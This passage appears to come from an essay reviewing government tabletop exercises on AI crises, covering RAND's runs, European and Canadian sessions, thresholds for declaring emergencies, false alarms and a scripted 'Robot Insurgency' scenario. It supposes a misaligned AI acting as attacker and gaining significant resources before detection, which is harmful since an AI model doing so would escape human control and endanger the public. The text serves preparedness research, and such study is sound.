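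Girven reports that RAND ran its AI crisis exercises 52 times in about a year, using nine scenarios. If officials get stuck on the same question in most of the runs, that is good evidence that they would get stuck on it in a real crisis. But the designers decide that an attack happens and how far it gets, so more runs wouldn't show how likely either is.

### Thresholds for an emergency

Later exercises found similar problems in other countries. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. Then a rival lets anyone download an equally capable model with few safeguards, and the government loses the influence it had over FlowGPT's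 developer.

The officials' difficulties in this scenario would also arise with a misaligned AI, although the scenario does not include one. They had no agreed threshold for declaring a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They also lacked a basic assessment of which systems were most exposed, and they had to rely on the developer's account of its model's risks. If the model were the attacker, that account might be wrong or come too late.

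A year earlier, RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear point at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on which AI capabilities or warning signs matter most. Somani and colleagues caution that containment may fail if an AI gains significant resources before anyone detects it. They recommend that developers set up escalation procedures and rehearse them regularly, and that governments consider making incident reports mandatory.

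A threshold agreed in advance would let defenders respond more forcefully in the first hours, when a small attacker is easiest to stop. It could also cause false alarms. If two false alarms a year each disconnected a country's major data centers for a day, officials might soon raise the threshold or ignore it, as military commanders have ignored warnings. A graduated response, starting with a brief disconnection of a few systems, would be easier to sustain.

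For a pathogen, defenders would have to act even earlier. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists biological surveillance and early warning among the capabilities to develop, along with monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread. In Canada, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, hosted a full day of scenarios with the government's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. Its report on the exercise, *AI National Security Scenarios*, calls its findings preliminary but urges governments to start assessing the most difficult scenarios immediately.

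Smith and colleagues suggest that future runs of Robot Insurgency could let participants trace the attack quickly, or start with better-protected infrastructure. Comparing those runs with the first four would show whether the changes help officials reach a decision. To learn whether their decision would stop an AI, researchers would have to replace the scripted attacker with one that could lose.
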